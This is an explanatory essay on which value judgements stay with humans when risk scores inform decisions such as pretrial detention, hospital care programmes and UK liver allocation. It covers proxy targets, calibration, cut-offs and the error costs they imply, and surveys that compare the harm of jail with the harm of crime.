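# Which value judgements must stay with humans when predictive systems inform decisions

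## What is a prediction, and where do value judgements enter a decision based on one?

Predictive systems use records of past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. Courts use them to estimate the chance that police will arrest a defendant again, hospitals the chance that a patient has a disease, and banks the chance that a borrower will stop paying. Some are machine-learning models, and others are point systems simple enough to work out on paper. The estimate goes to someone who must then decide, for example, whether to release the defendant, operate on the patient or make the loan.

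An estimate of likelihood doesn't by itself settle what to do. A judge who learns that a defendant has a 30% chance of a new arrest still has to decide whether 30% is enough to justify jail. That depends on how bad the new arrest would be, how bad jail would be, and what the state owes a person whom no court has convicted. Deciding these things requires value judgements, which are judgements about what is good, bad, fair or owed to someone. People disagree about how cleanly anyone can separate these judgements from the prediction, and about who should make them.

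### One decision in two steps

Much of the research studies the decision to release or detain a person awaiting trial. In the United States, a defendant comes before a judge within a day or two of arrest. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) lists what the judge can usually do: release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as a location monitor, demand money as bail, or keep the defendant in jail until trial. The choice should depend on the danger to the public, the chance that the defendant won't come back to court, or both.

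Many courts now use a tool to estimate those risks, most commonly the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports that hundreds of localities across at least 26 states have adopted it. Staff look up nine facts, including the defendant's age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates, and add up points. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. A score of 4, for example, has no consequence at this stage.

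The consequence of a score comes from a second document, the Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts use the tool, requires each locality to write its own matrix first. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, which ran a randomised evaluation in Dane County, Wisconsin, describes the equivalent document there as joining the scores to "a community's local policies and values". The judge weighs the matrix's result along with everything else and can decide differently.

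The same two steps also occur outside the courts. Beigang (2022) sets out a general model of them in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*. A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a probability. A decision function then takes that probability, and numbers for how good or bad each result would be, and returns an act. Beigang thinks it is a category mistake to call a decision accurate or to speak of the expected benefit of a prediction.

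Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, assign prediction and decision to separate roles, and note that different departments or even companies often fill them. They conclude that a prediction model is never unfair in itself, because only a decision changes anyone's life. They seem right that the harm comes from the decision, but that doesn't show that the modeller made no value judgements. Scantamburlo and colleagues also give the modeller duties, including providing whatever the decision-maker needs to decide fairly.

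### What the numbers mean

A prediction is an estimate, usually a probability, of whether a stated outcome will occur or is already present, as with a tumour in medical diagnosis. The target outcome is the recorded event or quantity that the builders set the system to predict. For the PSA's new-arrest score, the target is an arrest before trial, which is not the same as a crime. APPR counts a citation or summons as well as an arrest that ends in custody.

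A risk score is the number or category in which a system reports its prediction, and it need not be a probability. One example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). It belongs to a private firm, Equivant, formerly Northpointe, which first developed it in 1998 to assess offenders' risk of reoffending and their needs for treatment and supervision. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* made it famous in 2016 by testing it for racial bias in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide on release before trial. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that COMPAS, though famous as an algorithm, isn't machine learning, and that human judgement seems to have shaped much of it.

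COMPAS risk scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to the developer's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), each score is a rank within a comparison group of other offenders. A 4 means that about 30% of the group scored lower and about 60% scored higher. If the group were unusually violent, a low violence score would not imply a low risk of violence.

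To turn a score into a probability, someone has to track what happens to people with that score. Zottola and colleagues did this for 4,570 cases in Pennington County in which the court had released the defendant on a promise to return. Of people with a new-arrest score of 1, 13.6% were arrested again before trial, compared with 39.4% of those with a score of 4 and 49.7% of those with a score of 6.

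Predictions are calibrated if outcomes occur about as often as predicted, so that about 20% of the cases given a probability of 20% have the outcome. The PSA reports no percentages, so the nearest check is whether each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in different groups of people. In Pennington County, the score for missing court failed this check badly. Among white defendants, the share who made all their court dates fell as intended, from 84% at a score of 1 to 53% at a score of 6. Among Native American defendants, it rose from 43% to 60%. Record-keeping may explain some of this reversal, because staff could log a missed hearing or a new arrest for each case, but not both. Zottola and colleagues advised the county not to use that score to set release conditions.

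Calibration alone doesn't make a prediction useful. About 37% of all the released defendants were arrested again, so a system that gave every one of them a 37% chance of a new arrest would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't identify which defendants were more likely to be arrested.

To act on a score, a court or county usually picks a cut-off, the score at or above which someone takes or recommends an action. Suppose Pennington County had jailed everyone at or above a certain new-arrest score. A false positive is a case flagged for an outcome that does not occur, here a person jailed who would have had no new arrest. A false negative is a case not flagged in which the outcome does occur, here a person whom the court releases and the police then arrest. Simple arithmetic on the county's published rates gives roughly these numbers:

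| Scores the county would jail | People jailed | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 790 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 5 and 6 | 1,610 | 820 | 900 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 2,710 | 1,480 | 470 |

The prediction is identical in every row. Moving from the top row to the bottom removes about 830 false negatives and adds about 1,080 false positives, and whether that is a good trade depends on the error costs, meaning how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. (A short formula ties each cut-off to a ratio between the two.)

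The table could be filled in only because the court released all of these people. Had it jailed those above a cut-off, nobody would have learned which of them were false positives. A mistaken detention leaves almost no trace, unlike a mistaken release, which can end up in police records and the newspapers.

### Prediction and judgement

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that the recent advances in AI were advances in prediction, and that machine learning had lowered its cost. They ask what becomes more or less valuable as a result, and focus on what they call judgment, which they distinguish from prediction and describe as the work of finding out what each possible outcome is worth.

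In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a decision-maker chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ. Each combination of action and state has a payoff, u(x, θ). A prediction s changes the probabilities of the possible states to F(θ|s), and the decision-maker picks the x that maximizes the expected payoff, ∫u(x, θ)dF(θ|s). Textbook decision theory treats u as known, but in this model someone has to work it out, which takes time and effort. In the simplest pretrial case there are two actions (release, detain) and two states (new arrest, no new arrest), which makes four payoffs. The risk score provides the probability of a new arrest but none of these payoffs.

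Their own example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. If the bank knows the payment is fraudulent it refuses, and if it knows the payment is honest it approves, so it hardly needs to think about values. Once it is unsure, it has to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much by paying a thief. They also imagine a machine reporting that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone must still judge what a biopsy or doing nothing would be worth in each case. They leave open whether this should be the radiologist.

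In their model, they assume that only humans can do this work. They defended the assumption briefly in 2019, arguing that no AI could then work out a person's payoffs beyond some rudimentary experiments.

In later work, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb keep the distinction between prediction and judgment but broaden what they mean by judgment. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) still defines prediction as assigning probabilities to outcomes and judgment as assigning values to their consequences. But *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) splits judgment into "opportunity judgment", the ability to spot something worth improving, and "payoff judgment", the ability to know which action to take in a given state. Their example of payoff judgment is a doctor who can name a treatment once the diagnosis is known. That ability is at least partly know-how, and a doctor could have plenty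 of it without any view on what a patient's remaining years are worth.

Their "judgment" differs from a value judgement in a second way, because the payoffs in the 2019 model belong to whoever is deciding. A bank can estimate its payoffs partly from its accounts. A judge is deciding about someone else's liberty and other people's safety, and has no accounts that show how much weight to give a week in jail. Their point that full automation requires someone to specify the judgment in advance does carry over directly. A county that writes a release matrix is doing much the same, except that its judge can still depart from the result.

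The idea of this division of labour is older than computers. The German sociologist Max Weber demanded "value-freedom" of social scientists, meaning that they should stay aware of their own values and study other people's as facts, without judging them. He accepted that values guide the choice of what to study. A forecaster who reports a probability and leaves the decision to the court follows something like Weber's rule, though philosophers dispute whether anyone can follow it fully.

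### Five places where values enter

In the pretrial case, value judgements enter at five points, some of them well before a judge sees a score.

1. Which outcome to predict. The PSA keeps missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests apart. The COMPAS pretrial scale that Stanford Law School (2019) described in a factsheet merges them in part: a missed court date and a new felony arrest both count as "pretrial misconduct". A county that would answer the first with a text-message reminder and the second with jail can't tell from the score which one to expect.

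2. How bad each error is. Any cut-off takes a position on this, and so do verbal labels. The developers of the same COMPAS scale looked at how failure rates rose with the score and then cut the range into low, medium and high, which put half of all cases in the medium band.

3. How errors are shared among people. ProPublica followed 7,214 Broward County defendants for two years and treated any score above "low" as a flag. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, and Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, found that it roughly did: of defendants with a score of 7, 60% of the white and 61% of the black defendants reoffended. Both findings can hold at once. When two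 groups have different rates of the outcome, as Ludwig and Mullainathan note, no method short of perfect prediction can be calibrated for both and also give both the same false positive rate. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and more data won't decide it for them.

4. What counts besides the outcome. Two defendants with the same score may differ in whether a month in jail would cost them a job or leave children without a parent. The problem is larger in sentencing, where judges also weigh culpability, remorse and what the crime deserves. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term "omitted payoff bias" for what goes wrong when a system predicts one outcome and people treat it as the whole of what the decision-maker cares about.

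5. Whether to decide by prediction at all. A legislature could order release for everyone charged with a minor offence, whatever their score. Trials already work without forecasts, since a jury decides what the defendant did and not what the defendant is likely to do next. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of American adults found algorithms unacceptable for criminal justice decisions such as parole. It is hard to know how much of that is an objection to prediction, as parole boards make predictions too, and how much is an objection to machines.

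### Who might make these choices

Lawmakers, judges, officials, firms and the people affected could all make these value judgements, and in the pretrial system most of them already make some. State law usually guides the choice of target outcome; in New York it focuses on whether the defendant will return to court. County officials write the release matrix, and the agency that buys COMPAS picks the comparison group for its scores. Firms and other builders design the scales. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that builders or agencies sometimes set the cut-offs alone and sometimes set them together. Judges in Pennington County can override the scores.

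The role of the people affected varies most from field to field. A patient can usually refuse a biopsy, whatever the machine's estimate or the doctor's view of the odds, but a defendant can't refuse detention. In Pennington County, the public defender's office receives the scores before the first hearing and can argue about what they mean for the client, but by then other people have chosen the outcome to predict, the points and the local rules.

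## Which outcome should the system predict?

An accurate system can still direct help or punishment to the wrong people, because accuracy only measures how well it predicts its target outcome. Often no database records what the decision-maker cares about, such as illness or crime, so the builders use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. Their choice of proxy affects who gets flagged.

### Cost in place of illness

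Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had its inputs, its scores and the later health records of 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients at one academic hospital.

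The system used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider everyone else in roughly the top half. The score predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

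The two results are compatible because care for black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. A system that predicts spending accurately will reproduce that gap.

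They then trained three new systems on the same data in the same way, changing only the target:

| Target outcome | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

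Each system did best at predicting its own target, so a hospital can't use accuracy to choose between them. The choice can nearly double the share of black patients in the group most likely to get help.

In a separate simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier white patients above the original system's cut-off for sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%, a better-known result from the same work. None of the three retrained systems came close to 46.5%.

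The programme existed partly to save money, and a hospital that wanted mainly to cut spending could defend predicting cost, as in the first row of the table. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, add that hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers, so cost was a natural thing to predict. Predicting cost would be harder to defend for a hospital that wanted to help the sickest patients. A simple count of chronic conditions is also flawed, because it ignores severity and misses undiagnosed illnesses.

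The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, with the same training method and inputs, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Five years of life

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for offering livers in March 2018. The scheme covers livers donated after brain death and ranks most adults on the waiting list by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with a particular liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

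The five-year limit can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 35 years with one, and a 65-year-old would live nine months without one and 15 years with one. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 32.5 years and the older one 14.25. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 2.5 years and the older one 4.25, so the older patient gets the liver.

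Narayanan, Wang and colleagues also point out, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, that most groups of patients have an expected survival with a transplant of about 4.5 of the five years. Because that half of the subtraction hardly varies, the score ranks people mainly by how soon they would die without a transplant. It therefore mostly measures need, although it was meant to measure benefit.

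The developers chose five years because they had no data beyond that. In 2015 a patient group warned them that the limit would understate what younger patients stood to gain. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* later reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. The difference in waiting times doesn't show how much the five-year limit contributed, but it is consistent with the patient group's warning.

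A lifetime horizon wouldn't be neutral either, because it would often put a 30-year-old who could wait two years ahead of a 65-year-old with months to live. Better follow-up data would improve both estimates, but it wouldn't settle whether a transplant service should save the most years of life or the people closest to death.

Patients with cancer were disadvantaged for another reason. The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data, a fault that Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. As Narayanan and colleagues explain, changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" could raise their predicted survival without a transplant, and so lower their priority. For about three years, the score rarely directed livers to cancer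 patients. A reader of Narayanan and colleagues' essay objected that some lower priority may be right, because young people with cancer often have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant if the cancer returns. Even so, the mistake was in the predicted likelihoods, and better modelling could correct it without changing the aim.

The scheme has since changed, mostly in its estimates. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that the scheme adopted new estimates in October 2022 and stopped giving weight to being a hospital inpatient in May 2023. Neither change lengthens the five-year horizon. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Narayanan and colleagues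 accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced, but suspect that the move from regional to national sharing explains part of the gain.

### Arrest in place of crime

The pretrial scores described earlier predict arrests, because courts have no record of crimes that the police never discover. The difference between arrests and offences matters when the police catch offenders in some groups more often than in others. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 15% and 7.5%. A perfectly calibrated arrest score would rate the first group as twice as risky, although both groups offend equally often.

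Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that arrests in the United States probably overstate offending by black people because police watch them more closely. Nobody can measure reoffending itself, so it is hard to say how large the distortion is. This also makes arrest data harder to correct than data on medical spending, which Obermeyer and colleagues could compare with diagnoses and blood tests. Courts have no second record of what each released defendant did.

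### The case against "predictive optimization"

Wang and colleagues think such problems are common enough to cast doubt on a whole class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization". These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and someone then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. Wang and colleagues include COMPAS, though, as noted earlier, others deny that it is machine learning. The argument has four premises.

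1. Developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the public has accepted these systems on that basis. A system has to keep these promises, at a minimum, to be legitimate.
2. Seven problems stand in the way. A good prediction may not point to a useful action. The target differs from what people care about. The training data doesn't match the place of use. Social outcomes are hard to predict. Errors fall unevenly on different groups. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings. And people change their behaviour to get better scores.
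3. These problems come from the basic steps of building such a system, so developers can't engineer them away and keep what made the approach attractive.
4. The problems occur in practice. Wang and colleagues examined eight systems, for uses including bail, child welfare, hiring and credit, and found at least partial evidence of every problem in every system.

"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that anyone who wants to use such a system must first answer the paper's seven objections, so critics no longer have to prove harm each time. The paper doesn't call for a ban, and it asks less of low-stakes uses, such as a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday.

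The fourth premise is better supported for some systems than for others. Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of six of the seven problems for COMPAS, but for Velogica, a life-insurance tool, the evidence was partial or circumstantial on all seven. They attribute such gaps to company secrecy and a lack of research, which may be right, but the premise is still weaker where the evidence is missing.

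A more general reply is that human decisions rest on proxies too. A judge without a risk score may learn which released defendants the police arrested again, but not which of them committed crimes. People also don't reliably correct a bad target. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had a large say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores, and 29.2% if the hospital had picked those with the worst predicted health.

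Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and they acknowledge that written rules can favour well-organised interest groups. But they respond that people can at least argue about a written rule in public. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, officials put health workers near the front of the queue partly because of their risk and partly because they had earned it. A ranking by predicted risk of death would have left out the second reason.

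The reply does seem to damage the first premise. A system can fall short of its vendor's promises and still do better than the judge or rule it replaces. Wang and colleagues allow for this near the end, where they say a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do serious harm. After that concession, their argument is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. Putting it on the state seems right for detention, since a defendant can't take their case to a different court with a different tool. They also give too little weight to the fact that outsiders can test a written target. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues could retrain the hospital's system on a different outcome, which nobody could do with its doctors.

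### Can anyone predict the outcomes officials want?

Newer research is relevant to the fourth of the seven problems, the limits of prediction. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used a long-running survey of children born in large American cities around 2000. They tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including school suspensions, health and family income, from data collected between birth and age 9. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and tested the ones they chose on families that weren't in the training data.

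Their measure was R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from giving everyone the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A value of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average. The median across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of them the models did no better than the average. The median gain from using more complex models instead of one with a single input was only 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Outcomes about the parents had a median of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers alone. An agency planning help for teenagers might therefore find that the easiest outcomes to predict are about their parents.

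Risk scores may still be useful despite these results. Rough arithmetic on the Pennington County figures gives the PSA's new-arrest score an R² of only about 0.05, which means that the score leaves most of the variation between individuals unexplained. Yet the arrest rate at the highest score was more than three times the rate at the lowest. That difference may be enough to decide who gets a reminder call, but not who goes to jail.

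The results also come from one survey, with 2,121 families in the analysis and six years between the inputs and the outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues note that larger government datasets may allow better predictions, and that they didn't test newer methods, including models pretrained on many other tables of data. But even with better methods, people would still be tempted to choose a target because it is easy to predict.

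### Ranking by need or by benefit

Even a perfect prediction of who will do badly doesn't show who would benefit from help. Suppose one tenant has a 90% chance of becoming homeless without help and an 85% chance with it, while another has a 50% chance without help and a 20% chance with it. A ranking by risk puts the first tenant ahead, but help would lower the second tenant's risk by 30 percentage points and the first's by only 5.

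Liu and colleagues define the two policies formally. Y(0) is whether the bad outcome happens without help, Y(1) is whether it happens with help, and X is what is known about the person. Ranking by risk uses the expected value of Y(0) given X, and ranking by benefit uses the expected value of Y(0) − Y(1) given X. Most deployed systems don't quite do either, because they predict the outcome from past records in which some people got help and others didn't. A group can therefore look safe because earlier help worked.

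The hospital programme relied on the assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most. That may often be true, but predicting how sick patients will be can't confirm that the programme helps them most. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out of school, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on pupils' outcomes. By contrast, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The two programmes differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the trial measured whether the advising helped students.

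Benefit is harder to estimate than risk. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, so researchers have to compare similar people, ideally after assigning the help at random. Without random assignment, a caseworker's unrecorded reasons for helping one person and not another can distort the result. If caseworkers never helped a certain kind of person, researchers can't tell from the records what help would have done.

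There is also a moral case for ranking by need, since many people think the worst-off have the first claim on help, even if it would do more measurable good elsewhere. Liu and colleagues accept this reason but want agencies to state it openly. They give the example of supervised release before trial. Under some American guidance, courts should impose the least restrictive conditions that will work, while under other guidance, scarce support should go to the people least likely to succeed. What counts as support also varies. In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Closer monitoring can make the recorded outcomes worse by catching more breaches of its own rules.

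Agencies must also decide how strictly to follow the ranking. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare serving the top category first with giving every category a fixed share. If there are 150 places for 100 people in high need and 100 in moderate need, strict ranking serves everyone in the first group and half of the second. If the budget falls to 100 places, strict ranking serves nobody in the second group. A 60:40 split would give the groups 90 and 60 places before the cut and 60 and 40 after it, so their relative chances wouldn't change. But after the cut, 40 people in high need would go without help while 40 in moderate need received it. The model is deliberately simple, but it shows that the same ranking can treat the lower group very differently once money runs short.

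### What to state before fixing a target

Before a court, hospital or agency sets a target, or lets a supplier set one, it should have to state four things. The first is its aim, in words specific enough that a target could conflict with them. "Improve care" would fit any row of the hospital table, but "help the sickest patients" rules out the first row. If the system will allocate help, the institution should also state in its aim whether need or benefit comes first.

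It should then state which proxy it uses, who creates the underlying records, and whose cases those records miss. If other targets are available, it should train a version of the system on each and publish how the group of people flagged changes. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with data the hospital already held.

The choice of time horizon also needs a reason. A lack of longer-term data may explain a five-year limit, but it doesn't justify giving no value to survival beyond five years. Horizons can also vary from person to person without anyone choosing that. For example, a pretrial score that counts any arrest before trial covers a longer period for defendants whose cases move slowly.

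Finally, the agency should list the outcomes left out and say who can still take them into account. In a pretrial case, the judge can do this. But under the liver scheme, Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old on the waiting list whose case Narayanan and colleagues describe, found that her doctors couldn't override the score and that she had no way to appeal.

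## What does a cut-off on a risk score say about the worth of each error?

A clinic that knows a patient's probability of disease must still choose the probability at which it will call patients back for more tests. In doing so, it decides how many healthy people it will worry and inconvenience to avoid missing one who is ill, even if nobody at the clinic thinks of it that way. The clinic can calculate a cut-off from how bad it considers a false alarm compared with a missed case, and it can work backwards from an existing cut-off to find the comparison it implies.

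### From error costs to a cut-off

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, c_FP the harm from a false positive (calling back a healthy patient) and c_FN the harm from a false negative (sending an ill patient home). Assume for now that correct decisions cause no harm.

1. If the clinic calls the patient back, it makes an error only if the patient is healthy, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP.
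2. If it sends the patient home, it makes an error only if the patient is ill. The expected cost is p × c_FN.
3. Calling the patient back is at least as good when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN.
4. Solving for p gives the rule: act when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should call back anyone whose probability is at least 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Conversely, a cut-off of t implies that a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm.

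| Cut-off | Implied error costs |
|---|---|
| 5% | A false negative is 19 times as bad as a false positive |
| 10% | A false negative is 9 times as bad |
| 20% | A false negative is 4 times as bad |
| 50% | The two are equally bad |
| 91% | A false positive is about 10 times as bad as a false negative |

The 91% row roughly matches the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A patient deciding about their own biopsy might choose a cut-off of 5% or 20%, depending on how they feel about surgery and cancer.

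Inferring the ratio from the cut-off assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that whoever set the cut-off could have put it elsewhere. A hospital that offers extra care to the top 3% of its patients may only have enough nurses for 3%. And when scores come in steps, a cut-off only narrows the ratio to a range. Suppose Pennington County jailed everyone with a new-arrest score of 5 or 6 and released everyone with a 4. Police arrested about 49% of the released defendants with a 5 and 39% of those with a 4. By the formula, the county would be treating a missed arrest as at least as bad as a needless detention, but not much more than one and a half times as bad.

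That would be an odd position for a county to take, since a "new arrest" can be a citation. The formula also leaves out something important about jail.

### Jail harms the people who would have offended too

The clinic's formula assigns no harm to a correct decision. That is roughly right for calling back a patient who turns out to need treatment, but jail takes away people's liberty, and often their work, whether or not they would have committed a crime.

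Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a more general formula that puts a value on all four possible results:

cut-off = (TN − FP) / [(TN − FP) + (TP − FN)]

Here TN is the value of a true negative, such as releasing someone who then commits no crime, and the other letters work in the same way. If both kinds of correct decision have a value of zero, this becomes the clinic's formula. For detention, let J be the harm that jail does to the person inside and V the harm that the crime would do to its victim. A true negative is worth 0, a false negative −V, and a false positive and a true positive are both worth −J. The top of the fraction is then J, the bottom is J + (V − J) = V, and the rule becomes:

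detain when p ≥ J / V

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) use the same rule in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They write c for the harm of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented, and count that harm for every person detained. They find that detaining someone is worthwhile only when the probability that the person will commit a violent crime exceeds c.

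The two rules give similar cut-offs when the crime is much worse than jail. If the crime is nine times as bad, the clinic's formula gives a cut-off of 10% and the detention rule gives 11%. If the two harms are equal, the cut-offs are 50% and 100%. If jail is worse than the crime, only the clinic's formula permits detention, and only at a high enough probability.

The clinic's formula still works if we redefine the harm of a false negative as the harm of the crime minus the harm of the jail time the defendant avoided. But an official asked how bad a missed crime is will probably think only of the victim, and putting that answer into the formula would set the cut-off too low.

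### How much jail is as bad as an assault?

American law requires something like a comparison of J with V, but it doesn't set numbers for either. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed detention before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), the law professors Stevenson and Mayson read that test literally, as requiring that detention prevent more harm than it causes. They also argue that, because the state may not punish people before trial, it must count the harm to the detainee in full.

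To compare the harms, they ran a survey, which Stevenson described on UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then made a series of choices, such as between a month in jail and a burglary. If they chose the month, the next question raised it to a year. After a few of these choices, they answered an open question about how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. The survey did the same for robbery and serious assault.

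Respondents had to imagine both harms happening to themselves. Stevenson and Mayson feared that if they asked about jail for "George" and a burglary for "Maria", people would assume George had done something to deserve jail. They compare their method to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society.

The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers varied widely around these medians, however. Carter (2021), in *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention*, a blog post written before the article's publication, gives the jail time that respondents at different percentiles thought as bad as each crime:

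| Crime | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 hour | 5 hours | 1 day | 1 week | 2 months |
| Robbery | 1 hour | 6 hours | 3 days | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Assault | 1 day | 5 days | 1 month | 6 months | 3.5 years |

Stevenson and Mayson then asked whether any risk score could pick out people dangerous enough to detain. In one study of COMPAS, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of an arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month each to prevent one such arrest. If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, J / V is 1, so the court would need to be certain of an assault to justify detention, and detaining someone with a 2.5% risk would do 40 times as much harm as it prevents.

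A court that jails this whole group for a month is acting as if a violent offence were as bad as 40 months in jail. Some respondents did think so. At the 75th percentile of their answers, the harm of detention is still nearly seven times the benefit, but at the 90th percentile, where an assault is as bad as 42 months in jail, harm and benefit are about equal.

The 2.5% figure is based on arrests, and some violent offences never lead to an arrest. But even if the true rate were five times as high, the court would still have to jail eight people for a month to prevent one violent offence.

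Counting arrests over a longer period doesn't change the result much either. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) looks at arrests for violent felonies over the whole period before trial, typically 6 to 24 months, and puts the rate at 2% to 5% of defendants in most places. If 3% of defendants would be arrested for a violent felony, a tool must flag those people 32 times as often as everyone else for its "high risk" flag to be right half the time. Existing tools seem to manage a ratio of 2 to 6. At a ratio of 6, about 16% of the flags are correct, so a court would have to detain about six people to prevent one arrest for a violent felony. If each spent six months in jail, the total would be about 38 months, close to the 40 from the COMPAS figures.

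Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores doesn't change the ratio at each cut-off, as long as people stay in the same order. A better tool would need more informative evidence about each defendant.

In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson describe a detention that might pass their test. If a person had a 50% chance of committing a serious assault within two weeks, and the court held them for only those two weeks, such detentions would prevent an average of one assault per month of jail.

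### Objections to the sums

The harm to detainees may deserve less weight than the harm to victims. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that judges and the public already give it less, partly because so many detainees are black, brown or poor. The most defensible reason for doing so is that accused people may bear some blame for the risk they pose. Stevenson and Mayson think this reasoning conflicts with the presumption of innocence, but they admit that in some cases it seems unjust not to favour a person whom the defendant has credibly threatened.

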